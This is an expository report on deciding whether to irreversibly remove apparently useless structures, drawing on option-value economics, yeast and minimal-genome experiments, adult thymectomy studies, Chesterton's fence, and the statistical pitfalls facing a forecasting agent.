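# Removing what may matter later: irreversible decisions, option value and deep uncertainty

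## The decision and the ideas it needs

Economics, decision theory and ethics all study irreversible choices. One such choice, which arises in very different settings, is whether to remove something that appears to do nothing. Removing it brings a gain, such as money, space or simplicity, but nobody can be certain that it will stay useless, and nobody can bring it back.

A surgeon may have to decide whether to remove an organ, a government whether to build a road through a wetland, and an engineer whether to delete a file that no program seems to open. The best-known example of this kind of choice is Chesterton's fence, the English writer G. K. Chesterton's story of a reformer who wants to clear away a fence because he sees no use for it. The details of these cases differ widely, but the same few terms can describe them all.

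Here, a "structure" means anything removable that might have a function, such as an organ, a gene, a species, a rule, a file, an institution or even a civilisation. A structure is redundant if removing it would cause no loss in any condition that matters. People who call something redundant usually have evidence from only some of those conditions. For example, a hospital's backup generator sits idle while the mains supply works. An administrator who disconnected it for a year without a power cut would see no harm, but would learn only that the hospital can do without the generator while the mains supply works.

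A removal is irreversible if undoing it is impossible, or so costly that nobody would do it. Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, argue that what counts is whether people can repair the consequences. They are answering the objection that every decision is irreversible because no one can return to the moment before it. A manufacturer's decision to make too much this month is reversible for practical purposes, because the manufacturer can make less next month at little loss. They contrast this with the geysers of Yellowstone National Park. The decision to protect the geysers is reversible, since legislators could repeal the protection and open the hot water below the park to power companies. But building a power station there would be irreversible, because after enough years of pumping, the underground pressure that drives the geysers would be gone, and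 no later law or technique would restore it.

This report also distinguishes risk from deep uncertainty. Under risk, a decision-maker can list the possible outcomes and put a defensible probability on each, as a roulette player can. Under deep uncertainty, either nobody can defend a single set of probabilities or nobody can even list all the outcomes. Decisions about tropical forests come close to deep uncertainty. Fisher and Krutilla note that most of the endangered species in these forests are still undiscovered, and any estimate of the odds that an unknown plant will yield a medicine is little better than a guess.

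Option value is the general term for the value of keeping a choice open. Economists have argued since the 1960s about where that value comes from, and they have used the term for two different quantities.

### Three reasons to keep a thing

People may want to keep a structure for different reasons. The simplest is that it has a known use. For example, forests and wetlands regulate supplies of fresh water, build soil and break down waste. A planner can count these services like any other benefit, though they may be hard to price.

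Another reason is that the structure may have a use nobody has found yet. Fisher and Krutilla's example is a wild grass related to corn, which had recently been found in a remote, mountainous part of Mexico slated for development. A planner who had listed the known uses of that land a few years earlier would have given the grass no value. But the grass is perennial, whereas farmers must replant domesticated corn every year. Seed and preparation cost American farmers about $150 a hectare at the time, on some 28 million hectares, so a successful perennial hybrid might have saved them around $4 billion a year. Fisher and Krutilla call this figure highly conjectural, and it assumes a hybrid that did not exist when they wrote.

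The remaining reason to keep something is that it has worth apart from its use. Banzhaf (2016), in *The Environmental Turn in Natural Resource Economics*, recounts that the naturalist John Muir, when asked what rattlesnakes are good for, answered that they are "good for themselves". Such worth can also rest on a thing's history. *The Concept of the Irreplaceable*, an essay in environmental ethics, cites the temple of Abu Simbel, which engineers saved from the waters of the Aswan Dam at least partly because nothing could replace it. The essay treats the inference from "irreplaceable" to "worth preserving" with caution. Strictly speaking, every used train ticket is irreplaceable too, and the inference persuades people only in some cases.

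People easily confuse these reasons, sometimes on purpose. The ecologist Aldo Leopold complained that when a species without economic value is in danger, "and if we happen to love it", its defenders invent an economic value for it. His example was ornithologists who tried to save songbirds by claiming, on shaky evidence, that insects would otherwise eat everyone up. People can abuse appeals to possible future use in the same way, because almost anything might be useful some day. But possible use is still the main subject of what follows, because its weight depends more than that of the other reasons on what people may still learn.

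### A simple case in numbers

Suppose the owner of a structure gains 10 by removing it now. Removing it later would gain only 9, because of the delay. If the structure is still there later, it has a 10% chance of proving to be worth 60, and otherwise it is worth 0. The figures are in today's terms, and the unit could be money or anything else the owner cares about. The owner is risk-neutral, and so considers only the expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value times its probability.

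Removing the structure now yields 10. Keeping it for good yields an expected 0.1 × 60 = 6. An ordinary expected-value calculation therefore favors removal by 4, which is reasonable because the structure is worthless in nine cases out of ten.

The comparison does not use the 9. It considers only removing the structure today or keeping it for ever, but the owner could also leave it alone for now, try to find out what it is worth, and then decide. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's cost-benefit manual, describes the same gap in official practice. Most cost-benefit studies of a forest that could become farmland compare clearing it now with preserving it permanently, although governments can often postpone the decision.

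"Never remove" and "do not remove yet" are easy to confuse because both leave the structure in place on the first day. But an owner who is only waiting will still remove the structure if it turns out to be worthless, and will then get 9 instead of the 10 available at the start. Whether waiting is better than taking the 10 at once depends mainly on whether the owner can expect to learn anything in the meantime.

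### How economists came to value waiting

The idea that keeping a choice open has value in itself entered economics with Weisbrod (1964), *Collective-consumption services of individual-consumption goods*. Weisbrod imagined a private owner of land like Sequoia National Park who charges each visitor the most that visitor would pay and still cannot cover the costs. By the usual standard of efficiency, the park should close. Weisbrod objected that the owner cannot charge people who might want to visit one day and would pay something now to keep that possibility, including people who never go. With their payments added, the park might be worth its costs. Reiling and Anderson (1980), in *The Relevance of Option Value in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, list his conditions for this demand to be significant: people buy the good rarely and cannot be sure that they will want it, they cannot store it, and restarting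 production after a closure is very expensive. Hospitals and city transport meet these conditions as well as parks do.

John Krutilla, later Fisher's co-author, applied the idea to wild nature in a 1967 article, "Conservation Reconsidered". By Banzhaf's account, he had changed his mind. Nine years earlier, Krutilla had helped write a study of river development, including dams in Hells Canyon on the Snake River, that treated the appeal of wilderness as something outside economic efficiency. In the 1967 article, he counted the loss of a unique landscape as a real cost of building on it. He gave two reasons for leaning towards preservation. The first was that society can develop a preserved landscape later but cannot recover a developed one. The second was that technology keeps finding substitutes for timber and ore but cannot make canyons, so canyons were likely to become relatively more valuable.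 According to Resources' *"Conservation Reconsidered" Turns 50*, most economists remember the article for its list of reasons to value nature: people use it, they enjoy its mere existence, and they may want to keep the option of enjoying it later.

Weisbrod and Krutilla had not worked out how a decision should change when the decision-maker expects to know more later. Two papers did so in 1974. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) first criticised studies of pollution damage for treating a matter of probabilities as certain. They then considered a wilderness area that could be irreversibly developed, where the benefits of preservation are uncertain now but will become clearer with time. They showed that a decision-maker who takes account of this learning should put a higher value on preservation than one who ignores it. Henry (1974), in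 *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached much the same result from a current planning problem, a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace each uncertain quantity with its average will make irreversible decisions more often than they should. He called this the "irreversibility effect", a phrase that now stands for the claim that expecting to learn more is a reason to do less now of what cannot be undone.

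Arrow and Fisher called their extra value quasi-option value to distinguish it from Weisbrod's option value. It is the gain, if one waits, from being able to use what one learns in the meantime. The two are different quantities, though the "quasi" has led many readers to think of Arrow and Fisher's as a weaker version of Weisbrod's. For irreversible removals, quasi-option value is probably the more important of the two.

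Suppose someone has a one-in-ten chance of ever wanting to visit Weisbrod's park, and a visit would then be worth $60 more to her than the ticket costs. Her expected benefit is $6. If she would pay $7 today for guaranteed access, the extra dollar is option value, as economists eventually came to define Weisbrod's term. She pays it because she dislikes risk, which is also why people buy insurance. Someone indifferent to risk would pay exactly $6, and the option value would be zero.

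Option value can even be negative. Buying access is a gamble, since nine times out of ten she pays and never goes, and a cautious person might hold back for that reason. Economists disputed the point for years. Charles Cicchetti and Myrick Freeman argued in 1971 that option value is always positive for people who are averse to risk and unsure of their future demand. Richard Schmalensee showed a year later that it can be positive or negative. Reiling and Anderson reviewed the dispute and concluded that these economists had identified a premium for risk aversion. They also doubted that it belongs in public decisions, because Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind had shown in 1970 that the cost of bearing a risk falls almost to zero when a large population shares it.

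That objection does not apply to the value that Arrow and Fisher described four years later. Graham-Tomasi (1993), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stresses that they derived it for a risk-neutral decision-maker. This value comes from learning, and it requires at least two decisions with some new information arriving between them. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, uses a simple two-period model to show that it cannot be negative. Intuitively, a person who will be better informed tomorrow can always ignore the information and do what she would have done anyway, so expecting it cannot make waiting worth less.

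Graham-Tomasi argues that the prospect of better research into the value of tropical rainforests should lead to more conservation now, even though the research may find that the forests are worth less than people believe. If a forest turns out to be worth less, waiting does little more than delay the logging, but a finding that it is worth more is useful only if the forest is still standing.

The meaning of "option value" has shifted in the literature. Reiling and Anderson wanted to reserve the term for Weisbrod's idea, but by 1997 Fisher was using it for the 1974 idea, which had gained favour at the expense of Weisbrod's.

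The United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) contains a related idea without the mathematics. Its Principle 15 holds that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. This is a well-known version of the precautionary principle, a family of rules that call for protection against such harm before anyone has proved it. The economists of 1974 needed probabilities and a prospect of learning to get their result. The declaration requires neither, which makes it easier to invoke under deep uncertainty but much harder to use for deciding how much protection a given threat deserves. Its only guidance on that question is the word "cost-effective".

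### The order of the questions

Someone deciding about a particular structure does best to answer the questions in a certain order, because an early answer can make the later ones unnecessary.

1. Is the structure redundant in every condition that matters, or only in the conditions that somebody has tested? If it is truly redundant, the owner can remove it and stop here.
2. What could a prediction of its future worth settle, and what would still be open if the prediction were accurate?
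3. How far could anyone undo the removal, at what cost and how quickly? If the answer is "easily", the cheapest test may be to remove the structure and watch what happens.
4. What is it worth to wait? This depends on what the owner can expect to learn and on what the delay costs, and in some cases the delay does more damage than the removal would.
5. If nobody can defend the probabilities that such a calculation needs, which rule should replace it?
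6. If there is not enough money or room to keep everything that might matter, which structures should have priority?

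## Testing whether a structure is redundant

A structure that seems to do nothing may really do nothing, may be a spare, or may matter only in conditions that have not arisen yet. Watching it is not enough to tell these cases apart. The table below lists five such cases and what it would take to reveal each one.

| Why it looks useless | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| It has never been useful | A file that a programmer created by mistake | No single test; the tester has to rule out the other four explanations |
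| It was useful once | A fort on a border that has since moved | Finding out what it was for and whether that need could return |
| It is a backup | A hospital's spare generator | Switching off whatever it backs up |
| It is useful only in rare conditions | A storm drain in a dry town | Producing those conditions, or waiting for them |
| It is useful only together with something else | The resin of a two-part glue, with no hardener in the cupboard | Supplying the missing partner |

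The obvious test is to remove the structure and look for harm. In ordinary conditions, this test detects no harm in any of the five cases.

Backups and partners are easy to confuse because the importance of each depends on another structure. A backup matters when the other structure is missing, so an engineer looking for backups has to remove structures in combination. Finding partners requires adding structures, because a partner matters only when the other one is present. Structures that were once useful also need some care, since they may now serve a second purpose. For example, bats may spend the winter in a railway tunnel that has carried no trains for fifty years, and they would not appear in the railway's records.

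Removing a structure is harmless only if it was never useful or will never be needed again. No test shows either directly. A tester can only rule out possible functions one at a time, and each one ruled out makes a hidden function somewhat less likely.

### How much a clean test proves

Suppose an engineer thinks a structure has a 20% chance of having a function, and that the function, if there is one, shows in only one condition out of 50. She removes the structure in 30 conditions picked at random, puts it back each time, and sees no harm.

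If the structure has no function, 30 clean results are certain. If it has one, each test still has a 98% chance of missing it, so the chance that all 30 miss it is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of a function after the tests:

(0.20 × 0.55) / (0.20 × 0.55 + 0.80 × 1) ≈ 0.12

Thirty clean tests only lower the probability from 20% to 12%. She would need about 160 to lower it to 1%. If the function showed in half of all conditions, five clean tests would bring it below 1%.

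The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, so thirty days without the hospital's generator while the mains work count as only one test, and one test without a failure lowers the 20% only to 19.7%. But a tester who can guess the right condition can test it directly instead of sampling at random. The hospital would learn more from cutting the mains once than from years of ordinary days. This works only for conditions that somebody has thought of, which is one reason a good record of predictions about a structure may not be enough to decide whether to remove it.

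### Yeast genes in more than a thousand assays

Biologists have run this kind of test on a very large scale with baker's yeast. *Global analysis of the yeast knockout phenome* describes a collection of yeast strains, released by a consortium of laboratories in 2002, that each lack exactly one gene. About 80% of the deletions have no obvious effect when the yeast grows in a rich medium, the easiest condition a laboratory can offer.

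Hillenmeyer, Fung and colleagues (2008) ran 1,144 assays for *The chemical genomic portrait of yeast*, exposing yeast deletion strains to different chemicals and environmental stresses and measuring how well each strain grew. Some strains lacked both copies of a gene and others lacked only one. Across these assays, 97% of the deletions measurably affected growth. Someone who had tested the strains only in rich medium would have judged about four genes in five removable, and would have been wrong about nearly all of them.

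The 97% counts any measurable effect, however small. Hillenmeyer and colleagues conclude that nearly all genes are needed for *optimal* growth in at least one condition, which is a much weaker claim than that yeast would die without them. Wild yeast may also rarely encounter some of the chemicals tested. With so many assays, the statistical threshold matters a great deal. If each assay wrongly flagged a harmless deletion just once in a thousand times, 1,144 assays would flag about two-thirds of all harmless deletions at least once. The general finding is probably sound, but the exact percentage depends on the threshold the researchers chose.

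Because each strain lacks only one gene, the collection is also poor at revealing backups. To find those, researchers have to delete genes in pairs. *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function* reports on about 23 million double mutants covering some 90% of yeast genes. About 550,000 of them, or one in 40, showed negative interactions, meaning that losing both genes hurt the cell more than expected from the effects of losing each one separately.

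Few owners could test every combination of their structures. A thousand structures form about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three, so in practice people test only a few suspicious combinations.

### A bacterium with as few genes as possible

In *Design and synthesis of a minimal bacterial genome* (2016), Hutchison, Chuang and colleagues went further and tried to build the smallest genome on which a cell could still grow in the laboratory. They started from a synthetic copy of the genome of *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a bacterium with 901 genes, and removed everything that seemed removable.

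The researchers looked for genes the cell could spare by using transposons, which are pieces of DNA that insert themselves at scattered places and disrupt any gene they land in. If a cell survived with a disrupted gene, the researchers counted that gene as nonessential. They used about 16,000 such insertions and the biochemical literature to design a genome without 440 apparently nonessential genes. They divided the design into eight segments and tested each in a cell that kept the original version of the other seven. Only one segment produced living colonies, and those grew poorly.

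The main problem was that the test had stopped too early. Many genes turned out to be what the researchers call quasi-essential, meaning that a cell can live without them but grows slowly. The first survey had counted every surviving cell, including the slow ones. In a better survey, the researchers let the disrupted cells grow for more than 40 generations, so that the slow ones dropped out. They now classed 240 genes as essential, 229 as quasi-essential and 432 as nonessential. Four of the genes had earlier been annotated as a transport system for certain sugars, and in the first survey the cell had seemed able to do without them. After 40 generations, no cells with a disruption in any of the four were left. The transport system actually carries nucleosides, building blocks of DNA and RNA, into the cell.

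The second design kept the quasi-essential genes. This time all eight segments produced living cells when the researchers tested them one by one, although cells with one segment grew very badly at first because the researchers had also deleted a promoter, a stretch of DNA that switches on a neighboring gene. The eight segments combined did not produce a living cell.

Hutchison and colleagues attribute this to pairs of genes that do the same job. Suppose genes A and B can each supply something the cell cannot live without. Deleting either one does no harm because the other is still there, so both appear nonessential when tested separately. Deleting both kills the cell. If A and B were in different segments, each segment would pass its own test, but the combination would fail. The researchers found 26 candidate genes to put back. According to *Bacterial genome reductions*, biologists had met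 the same problem in another bacterium, *E. coli*, when they built the first reduced strains in 2002.

A test result can therefore stop being true when another structure is removed. The cell could spare gene B only while gene A was present. An owner who tests several structures separately and plans to remove them all should repeat the tests after each removal, because each removal may invalidate the earlier results.

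After further rounds, the researchers arrived at a living cell with 473 genes. They could not name a specific function for 149 of them, and for 79 of those they could not even suggest a broad category such as metabolism or the cell membrane. Yet most of the 79 mattered to the cell: 19 were essential, 36 were necessary for fast growth, and the other 24 were needed barely or not at all. Later work has identified functions only slowly, and *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides* still puts the share of genes with unknown functions at about 15%.

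The lack of a known function was weak evidence that a gene was dispensable. The researchers removed 134 of the 213 genes in the original genome that had no functional category, or 63%, compared with 43% of the 688 genes whose category they knew. But 55 of the 213, about a quarter, turned out to be necessary for life or for fast growth.

Even the final cell is minimal only for the conditions in which it grew. Its medium supplied almost all the small molecules a cell needs. Because glucose was plentiful, the researchers could delete 34 of the 36 genes for using other carbon sources. Hutchison and colleagues expect that a cell in a harsher environment would need more genes. Even in the easy environment, the minimal cell took about 180 minutes to double, compared with 60 for the original, and it formed odd filaments and bubbles. *Data Incompleteness May form a Hard-to-Overcome Barrier to Decoding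 Life's Mechanism* reports that a later version includes 19 of the deleted genes.

### The adult thymus

Nobody can run such experiments on people, so doctors who want to know whether an organ is redundant have to compare patients who lost it with patients who kept it. The two groups usually differ in other ways too.

The thymus, an organ in the upper chest, produces the immune system's T cells. Infants born without one have a severe immune deficiency, but in adults the organ shrinks and turns largely to fat. Surgeons sometimes remove it during heart or thyroid operations with little concern for the immune system, according to NEJM Journal Watch. As a medical student on the surgery wards, Kameron Kooshesh learned that the adult thymus "is thought to be vestigial", he told Harvard. In *Thymectomy and Cancer*, Vessey and Doll (1972) followed 382 patients whose thymus had been removed to treat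 myasthenia gravis, an autoimmune disease that weakens the muscles. Five died of tumors outside the thymus, compared with 5.5 expected from national rates. So few deaths could not rule out a moderate increase in risk, and Vessey and Doll asked for a longer follow-up.

In 2023, Kooshesh and his colleagues published a much larger comparison, using Massachusetts General Hospital records from 1993 to 2020. The ASCO Post's *Risk of Death, Cancer, and Autoimmune Disease Among Patients Undergoing Thymectomy* reports that they identified 1,420 patients who had their thymus removed and 6,021 controls who had similar chest surgery but kept theirs. The main analysis matched 1,146 of the patients with one control each. Within five years of surgery, 8.1% of the patients without a thymus had died, compared with 2.8% of the controls. Cancer was also more common in those without a thymus, at 7.4% compared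 with 3.7%.

Autoimmune disease was about equally common in the two groups. A difference appeared only when the researchers excluded patients who had already had an infection, cancer or autoimmune disease before surgery (12.3% against 7.9%). In blood taken on average 14 years after the operation, 22 patients without a thymus had about a third as much of the DNA marker of recent T-cell production as 19 controls.

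The study's weak point is why the patients had surgery. According to NEJM Journal Watch, 511 of the 1,146 patients had cancerous tumors of the thymus and 370 had suspected masses. Only 265 lost the organ during another operation or for unclear reasons. The controls were similar in age, race and sex, but Joule points out that most of them had come in for heart surgery. People with a tumor in the chest may well die sooner whether or not they still have a thymus. The researchers also found higher mortality in their patients than in the general US population (9.0% against 5.2%), but that comparison has the same problem.

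In *Perspective on thymectomy in adults* (2024), the neurologist Henry Kaminski objected to the 2023 study's "sweeping conclusion" and warned that it would do a disservice to patients who might need the operation. *Long-Term Cancer and Mortality After Thymectomy*, which he later wrote with Shelly, Ani and colleagues, repeated the comparison with 398 patients and 398 matched controls and found no excess deaths. The death rate among patients without a thymus was 0.63 times the controls' rate at five years (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 1.04) and 0.78 times at ten years (0.54 to 1.13). Cancers outside the thymus were about equally common, at 2.3% and 1.8%. These intervals rule out an increase in deaths close to the near-tripling reported in 2023. However, the controls were again heart patients, and their own illness may have raised their death rate enough to hide a modest harm from the operation.

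Comparing patients who have the same disease avoids much of this difficulty. *Minimally Invasive Total Versus Partial Thymectomy for Early-Stage Thymoma* compares people with early tumors of the thymus. Survival at five and ten years was as high among those who lost the whole organ as among those who lost part of it.

Other results still suggest that the adult thymus has a function. Kooshesh, Foy and colleagues (2025) followed up their earlier work in *Adult thymectomy is associated with increased mortality risk from cancer* and reported higher mortality from cancer but not from cardiovascular disease. In *Controversies and consensus on immune function and long-term health risks*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) review the later evidence on both sides, including a Finnish study that found no difference in survival between thymectomy patients and hernia patients, and a study of scans from more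 than 27,000 adults in which those with a healthier-looking thymus lived longer. A healthy thymus may just be a sign of good general health, so the scan study does not show that the thymus itself prolongs life.

The illnesses that led to surgery probably explain many of the excess deaths reported in 2023. The blood results are harder to explain away, and they suggest that the adult thymus still has some function, although its importance to health is unclear. This changes little for a patient with a tumor, because the benefit of removing the thymus is large. Removing a healthy thymus to get a better view of the heart brings much less benefit. Both Shelly and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues advise caution in that case, even though they disagree about the risks.

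### Chesterton's fence and the evidence of survival

Often nobody has run any tests at all. The owner still has one piece of evidence, which is that the structure exists.

In Chesterton's 1929 story, a reformer wants to clear away a fence. A wiser reformer tells him to go and think, and to come back when he can say what it is for. Then, the wiser reformer says in the passage Econlib quotes, "I may allow you to destroy it". Kevin Corcoran's Econlib essay explains that fences do not grow in fields like plants, so somebody must have put this one there for a reason. If a passer-by cannot see the reason, he has learned that his own knowledge is limited, but he has learned very little about the fence.

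A structure that somebody built for a reason may still be useless now, because the builder was mistaken or the need has passed. A gene had no builder whose reason we could look for. A structure's survival is good evidence that it is useful now only if useless structures tend to disappear.

Suppose one in five structures in a large collection is useful, and nobody ever removes a useful one. If people remove 10% of the useless ones each year, about 12% of those will be left after 20 years, and a structure still standing will have a 67% chance of being useful. If they remove 1% a year, most of the useless ones will still be there, and the chance will be only 23%, barely above the original 20%.

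Useless things disappear fastest where keeping them is a burden and people or natural selection continually remove them. A firm that pays rent on every warehouse will soon ask what each one is for, while old files on a cheap disk can sit there for decades because deleting them takes more effort than leaving them. Hutchison and colleagues describe how natural selection has stripped mycoplasmas, parasites that live in the rich and stable environment of an animal's body, of many genes that other bacteria need. Mycoplasmas now have the smallest genomes of any cells that can reproduce on their own. Yet the researchers could still remove 428 of one mycoplasma's 901 genes and have it live in a dish. Even a long period of selection leaves behind some things that are useless and others that are useful only in a different environment.

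Some structures last because they benefit someone other than the people they burden, and this happens in genomes too. The deleted genes included 73 that belonged to mobile elements or to systems for modifying and cutting DNA. Mobile elements can spread through a genome by copying themselves, whether or not they help the cell, while DNA-cutting systems can protect the cell from viruses. Both look equally useless in a dish without viruses, and because both have survived, survival doesn't distinguish them either.

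Corcoran makes the corresponding point about economic regulation. According to public choice theory, which applies economic analysis to politics, lobbyists obtain many regulations to protect themselves at the public's expense. A structure's survival can then even be evidence against its usefulness. Suppose lobbies protect the useless structures in the collection so well that only 1% disappear each year, while 5% of the useful ones disappear because nobody in particular defends them. After 20 years, the chance that a surviving structure is useful has fallen from 20% to about 10%.

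Critics can therefore object that Chesterton's argument protects bad rules. A harmful rule goes on doing harm while the reformer studies it, and the people who benefit from it can always say that she has not understood it yet. Corcoran replies that Chesterton asks for understanding and does not forbid removal. Once the reformer knows why the fence is there, removing it may be right. In his view, economists who criticize regulation have met Chesterton's demand, because they have a theory of why the rules exist and have measured their effects. He cites the economist Ronald Coase, who said that almost all the studies of regulation he had published as a journal editor found bad results. He also cites Clifford Winston of the Brookings Institution, who made an exception for environmental protection. Defenders of the rules may dispute these findings, but they need evidence to do so and cannot rely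 on the story of the fence.

The reply is good but incomplete, because the same interests can also shape a removal. Corcoran himself agreed, in answer to a reader, that much so-called deregulation only replaces old rules with new ones that suit special interests. Reformers should probably find out who wants a structure removed, as well as who built it.

Requiring an explanation before removal also has a drawback, and sometimes nobody can meet the requirement. Read literally, it would have stopped Hutchison and colleagues from deleting any of the 134 genes that had no functional category. They could delete genes they didn't understand because they had the full sequence and could put a gene back, so a mistake led only to a failed culture. A trial removal with such minor consequences can largely substitute for an explanation, but the case for understanding the structure first is much stronger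 when removal is final.

An owner who has evidence from both survival and tests should combine them, using survival to set the initial probability that the structure has a function and the tests to update it. Suppose again that any function would show in one condition out of 50, and that 30 independent tests find no function. For the structure from the well-weeded collection, the chance of a function falls from 67% to 53%, so it is still more likely to be useful than not. For the structure from the collection that lobbies protect, the chance falls from 10% to less than 6%.

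## Why accurate prediction does not settle the matter

An owner who cannot test a structure in every condition might instead let an agent, either a person or a machine, use forecasts to decide whether to remove it. Suppose the agent lacks some information about the structure but forecasts that removal will do no harm, and nearly all its past forecasts have come true. The agent may still have good reason to leave the structure alone. Its past forecasts may not have covered the effects of removal, and small risks add up over many removals. An agent that looks for the least valuable structures also tends to find the ones it has underrated, and its model may leave out the one possibility that matters.

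### Watching a structure and removing it

An agent can learn to predict a system by watching it, but removing a part changes that system. Suppose a hospital's mains supply has never failed in ten years of records. The lights have always been on, and an agent could predict them perfectly while ignoring the backup generator. Suppose also that in a second hospital, the electrician forgot to connect the generator. As long as the mains work, the two hospitals produce identical data, so the agent cannot tell from the data whether removing the generator would be dangerous, as in the first hospital, or harmless, as in the second.

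Records of power cuts would help, but an agent could misread them. If the generator can light only half the wards, the records will show that wards are darker when it is running, because it runs only when the mains have failed. An agent that mistook this correlation for an effect would expect the wards to be brighter without the generator.

In general, observation alone does not determine the effects of interventions. Several causal arrangements can usually produce the same observations, and an intervention can have different effects under each. More data of the same kind will not tell them apart. The agent has to intervene or add knowledge about causes, such as a wiring diagram.

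Even watching somebody else's removal may not reveal its effect. Suppose a county clears its hedgerows and its crop losses rise from 10% to 12%, while a neighboring county keeps its hedgerows and its losses rise from 7% to 11%. To find the effect of the clearing, an analyst needs to know what the first county would have lost with its hedgerows in place, which nobody observed. If its losses would have stayed the same, the answer is 10%, and clearing did harm. If they would have matched the neighbor's, the answer is 11%, and clearing did slightly less harm. If they would have risen by as many percentage points as the neighbor's, the answer is 14%, and clearing helped.

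The economists Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, describe these three assumptions with reference to research on the death penalty and handgun laws. They note that the three generally do not all hold at once, and that possibly none does.

An agent that acts is in a better position than one that only watches. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) considers agents that must bet on the results of their own actions. For example, an agent might have to bet on whether an action, repeated 100 times in the same situation, will produce a certain result more than 30 times. Nayebi proves that an agent that does well on average across such bets must have roughly correct probabilities for the results of its actions, in the sense that an observer could work them out from its bets.

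This guarantee covers only the actions that the agent bets on. It also weakens as the number of repetitions falls, and an agent that only ever bets on a single attempt can do well without an accurate model. Nobody can repeat an irreversible removal. Nayebi's proof for fully observed environments also assumes that the agent can get from any situation to any other, which an irreversible removal makes impossible. The agent may therefore know the effects of many actions it has practiced and still have no such guarantee for the removal. It has to reason from similar removals or from an understanding of how the structure works.

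Similar removals are harder to learn from than they look. Nayebi also shows that even someone who knows exactly what each action tends to do cannot, in general, work out what would have happened in a particular case under a different action. Suppose a fifth of wells run dry on farms that clear their woods, and a fifth run dry on similar farms that keep their woods. Clearing may have made no difference to any well, or it may have ruined some and saved as many others.

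### How small risks add up

Suppose the agent understands removals well enough to be 99.9% sure, each time, that no harm will follow. If it removes 1,000 structures and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one removal causes harm is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. To keep that chance below 1%, the agent would have to be about 99.999% sure of each removal.

The agent's errors are often correlated, because it uses the same model for every structure. If the model ignores droughts, the agent will misjudge every structure that matters only in a drought. The table compares independent errors with shared ones, with the chance of error held at 0.1% per structure.

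| Errors among 1,000 removals | Chance of at least one mistake | Typical number of mistakes if there are any |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 63% | One or two |
| Shared within ten groups of 100 | 1% | 100 |
| Shared by all | 0.1% | 1,000 |

In every row, the expected number of mistakes is one. Suppose each removal gains 1 and each mistake loses 500, regardless of what else goes wrong. The thousand removals then gain 1,000 and lose 500 on average, whether or not the errors are independent. If each removal is worthwhile on its own and the losses simply add, a thousand removals are worthwhile too, so the 63% chance of at least one mistake is not in itself a reason to stop.

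But harms do not always add up in this way. If any single mistake would be fatal, as on a spacecraft with no spare parts, independent errors are far more dangerous than shared ones. Shared errors are worse when the system can survive one loss but not many, as with the paired genes of the minimal bacterium.

When the same error affects many predictions, the pace of removal also matters. If harm appears quickly, an agent that removes structures one at a time can stop after the first failure and lose one structure instead of 1,000. But if the harm appears only in the next drought, all 1,000 may be gone before anyone notices.

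These figures also assume that the agent's stated confidence is accurate. An agent that claims 99.9% confidence but is right only 99% of the time will make, on average, ten mistakes in 1,000 removals.

### Why the lowest estimates are often too low

An agent that wants to clear out useless structures will start with the ones it rates lowest. A structure can rate low because it is worth little or because the agent has underrated it, and the lowest ratings usually reflect both.

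*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes why people who choose the option with the highest estimated value tend to be disappointed. Suppose three options are each worth 0, and a person's estimates of them are unbiased but have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will average 0.85, so a person who picks that option and believes the estimate will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. The lowest estimate will average −0.85, so an agent that uses it to choose what to remove will underestimate that option's value by 0.85 on average.

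The problem shrinks when the options' true values differ, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) fixes an error in their simulation. When the true values lie one standard deviation apart, the corrected average disappointment is 0.54 instead of 0.22, even though the person picks the best option 73% of the time.

Mudd et al. (2025) describe the same bias in companies that run many online experiments and use the same results to choose the winners and measure how well they work. The bias is larger when the data are noisier or the threshold for winning is stricter. By the same logic, an agent should have less trust in the ratings it acts on when they are more extreme.

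In a larger example, suppose 1,000 structures are worth 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 3, and removing each one gains 5. About 48 of them are truly worth less than 5. The agent's estimates are right on average, but their errors have a standard deviation of 4. Both the values and the errors follow a bell curve. If the agent removes everything it rates below 5, it removes about 159 structures. It believes they are worth 2.4 on average, but they are worth about 7.3. It expects to gain an average of 2.6 per removal but loses 2.3.

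Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the agent already knew about structures of that kind. Here, this means pulling every rating towards the average of 10:

corrected value = 10 + *w* × (rating − 10), where *w* = 3² / (3² + 4²) = 0.36

A structure rated 0 has a corrected value of 6.4, so the agent should keep it. Removal is justified only if the rating is below about −3.9, as it is for about three structures in 1,000.

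The correction is smaller for more reliable estimates. If the agent studies one structure closely enough to cut the standard deviation of its error from 4 to 1, *w* rises to 0.9, and a rating of 0 is corrected to 1. The agent should remove that structure and keep a poorly studied one with the same rating.

The remedy also depends on a sound starting average. An agent that wrongly set it at 4 would raise a rating of 0 to only 2.6 and still remove the structure. Evidence about why structures have survived can help set the average, since structures in a collection that people constantly weed deserve a higher starting average than structures that lobbies protect.

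### Possibilities missing from the model

Shrinking an estimate corrects for errors about possibilities the agent has considered, but not for unawareness, where the agent's model leaves out a possibility entirely. An agent cannot assign a probability to a particular event it has never thought of, so economists have looked for other ways to allow for such events.

*A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) studies people who choose today which options they will have tomorrow. Someone who books a restaurant, for example, chooses a menu now and a dish later. If she is certain to want steak, a menu of steak and fish is worth no more to her than a menu of steak alone. If she prefers the longer menu to either dish alone, she must think that she might want either one.

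Kreps assumed that adding options to a menu never makes it worse, and that choices between menus meet a consistency condition. He proved that anyone whose choices meet these conditions acts as if she had a list of possible future tastes, valued each menu by its best option for each taste, and added up those values.

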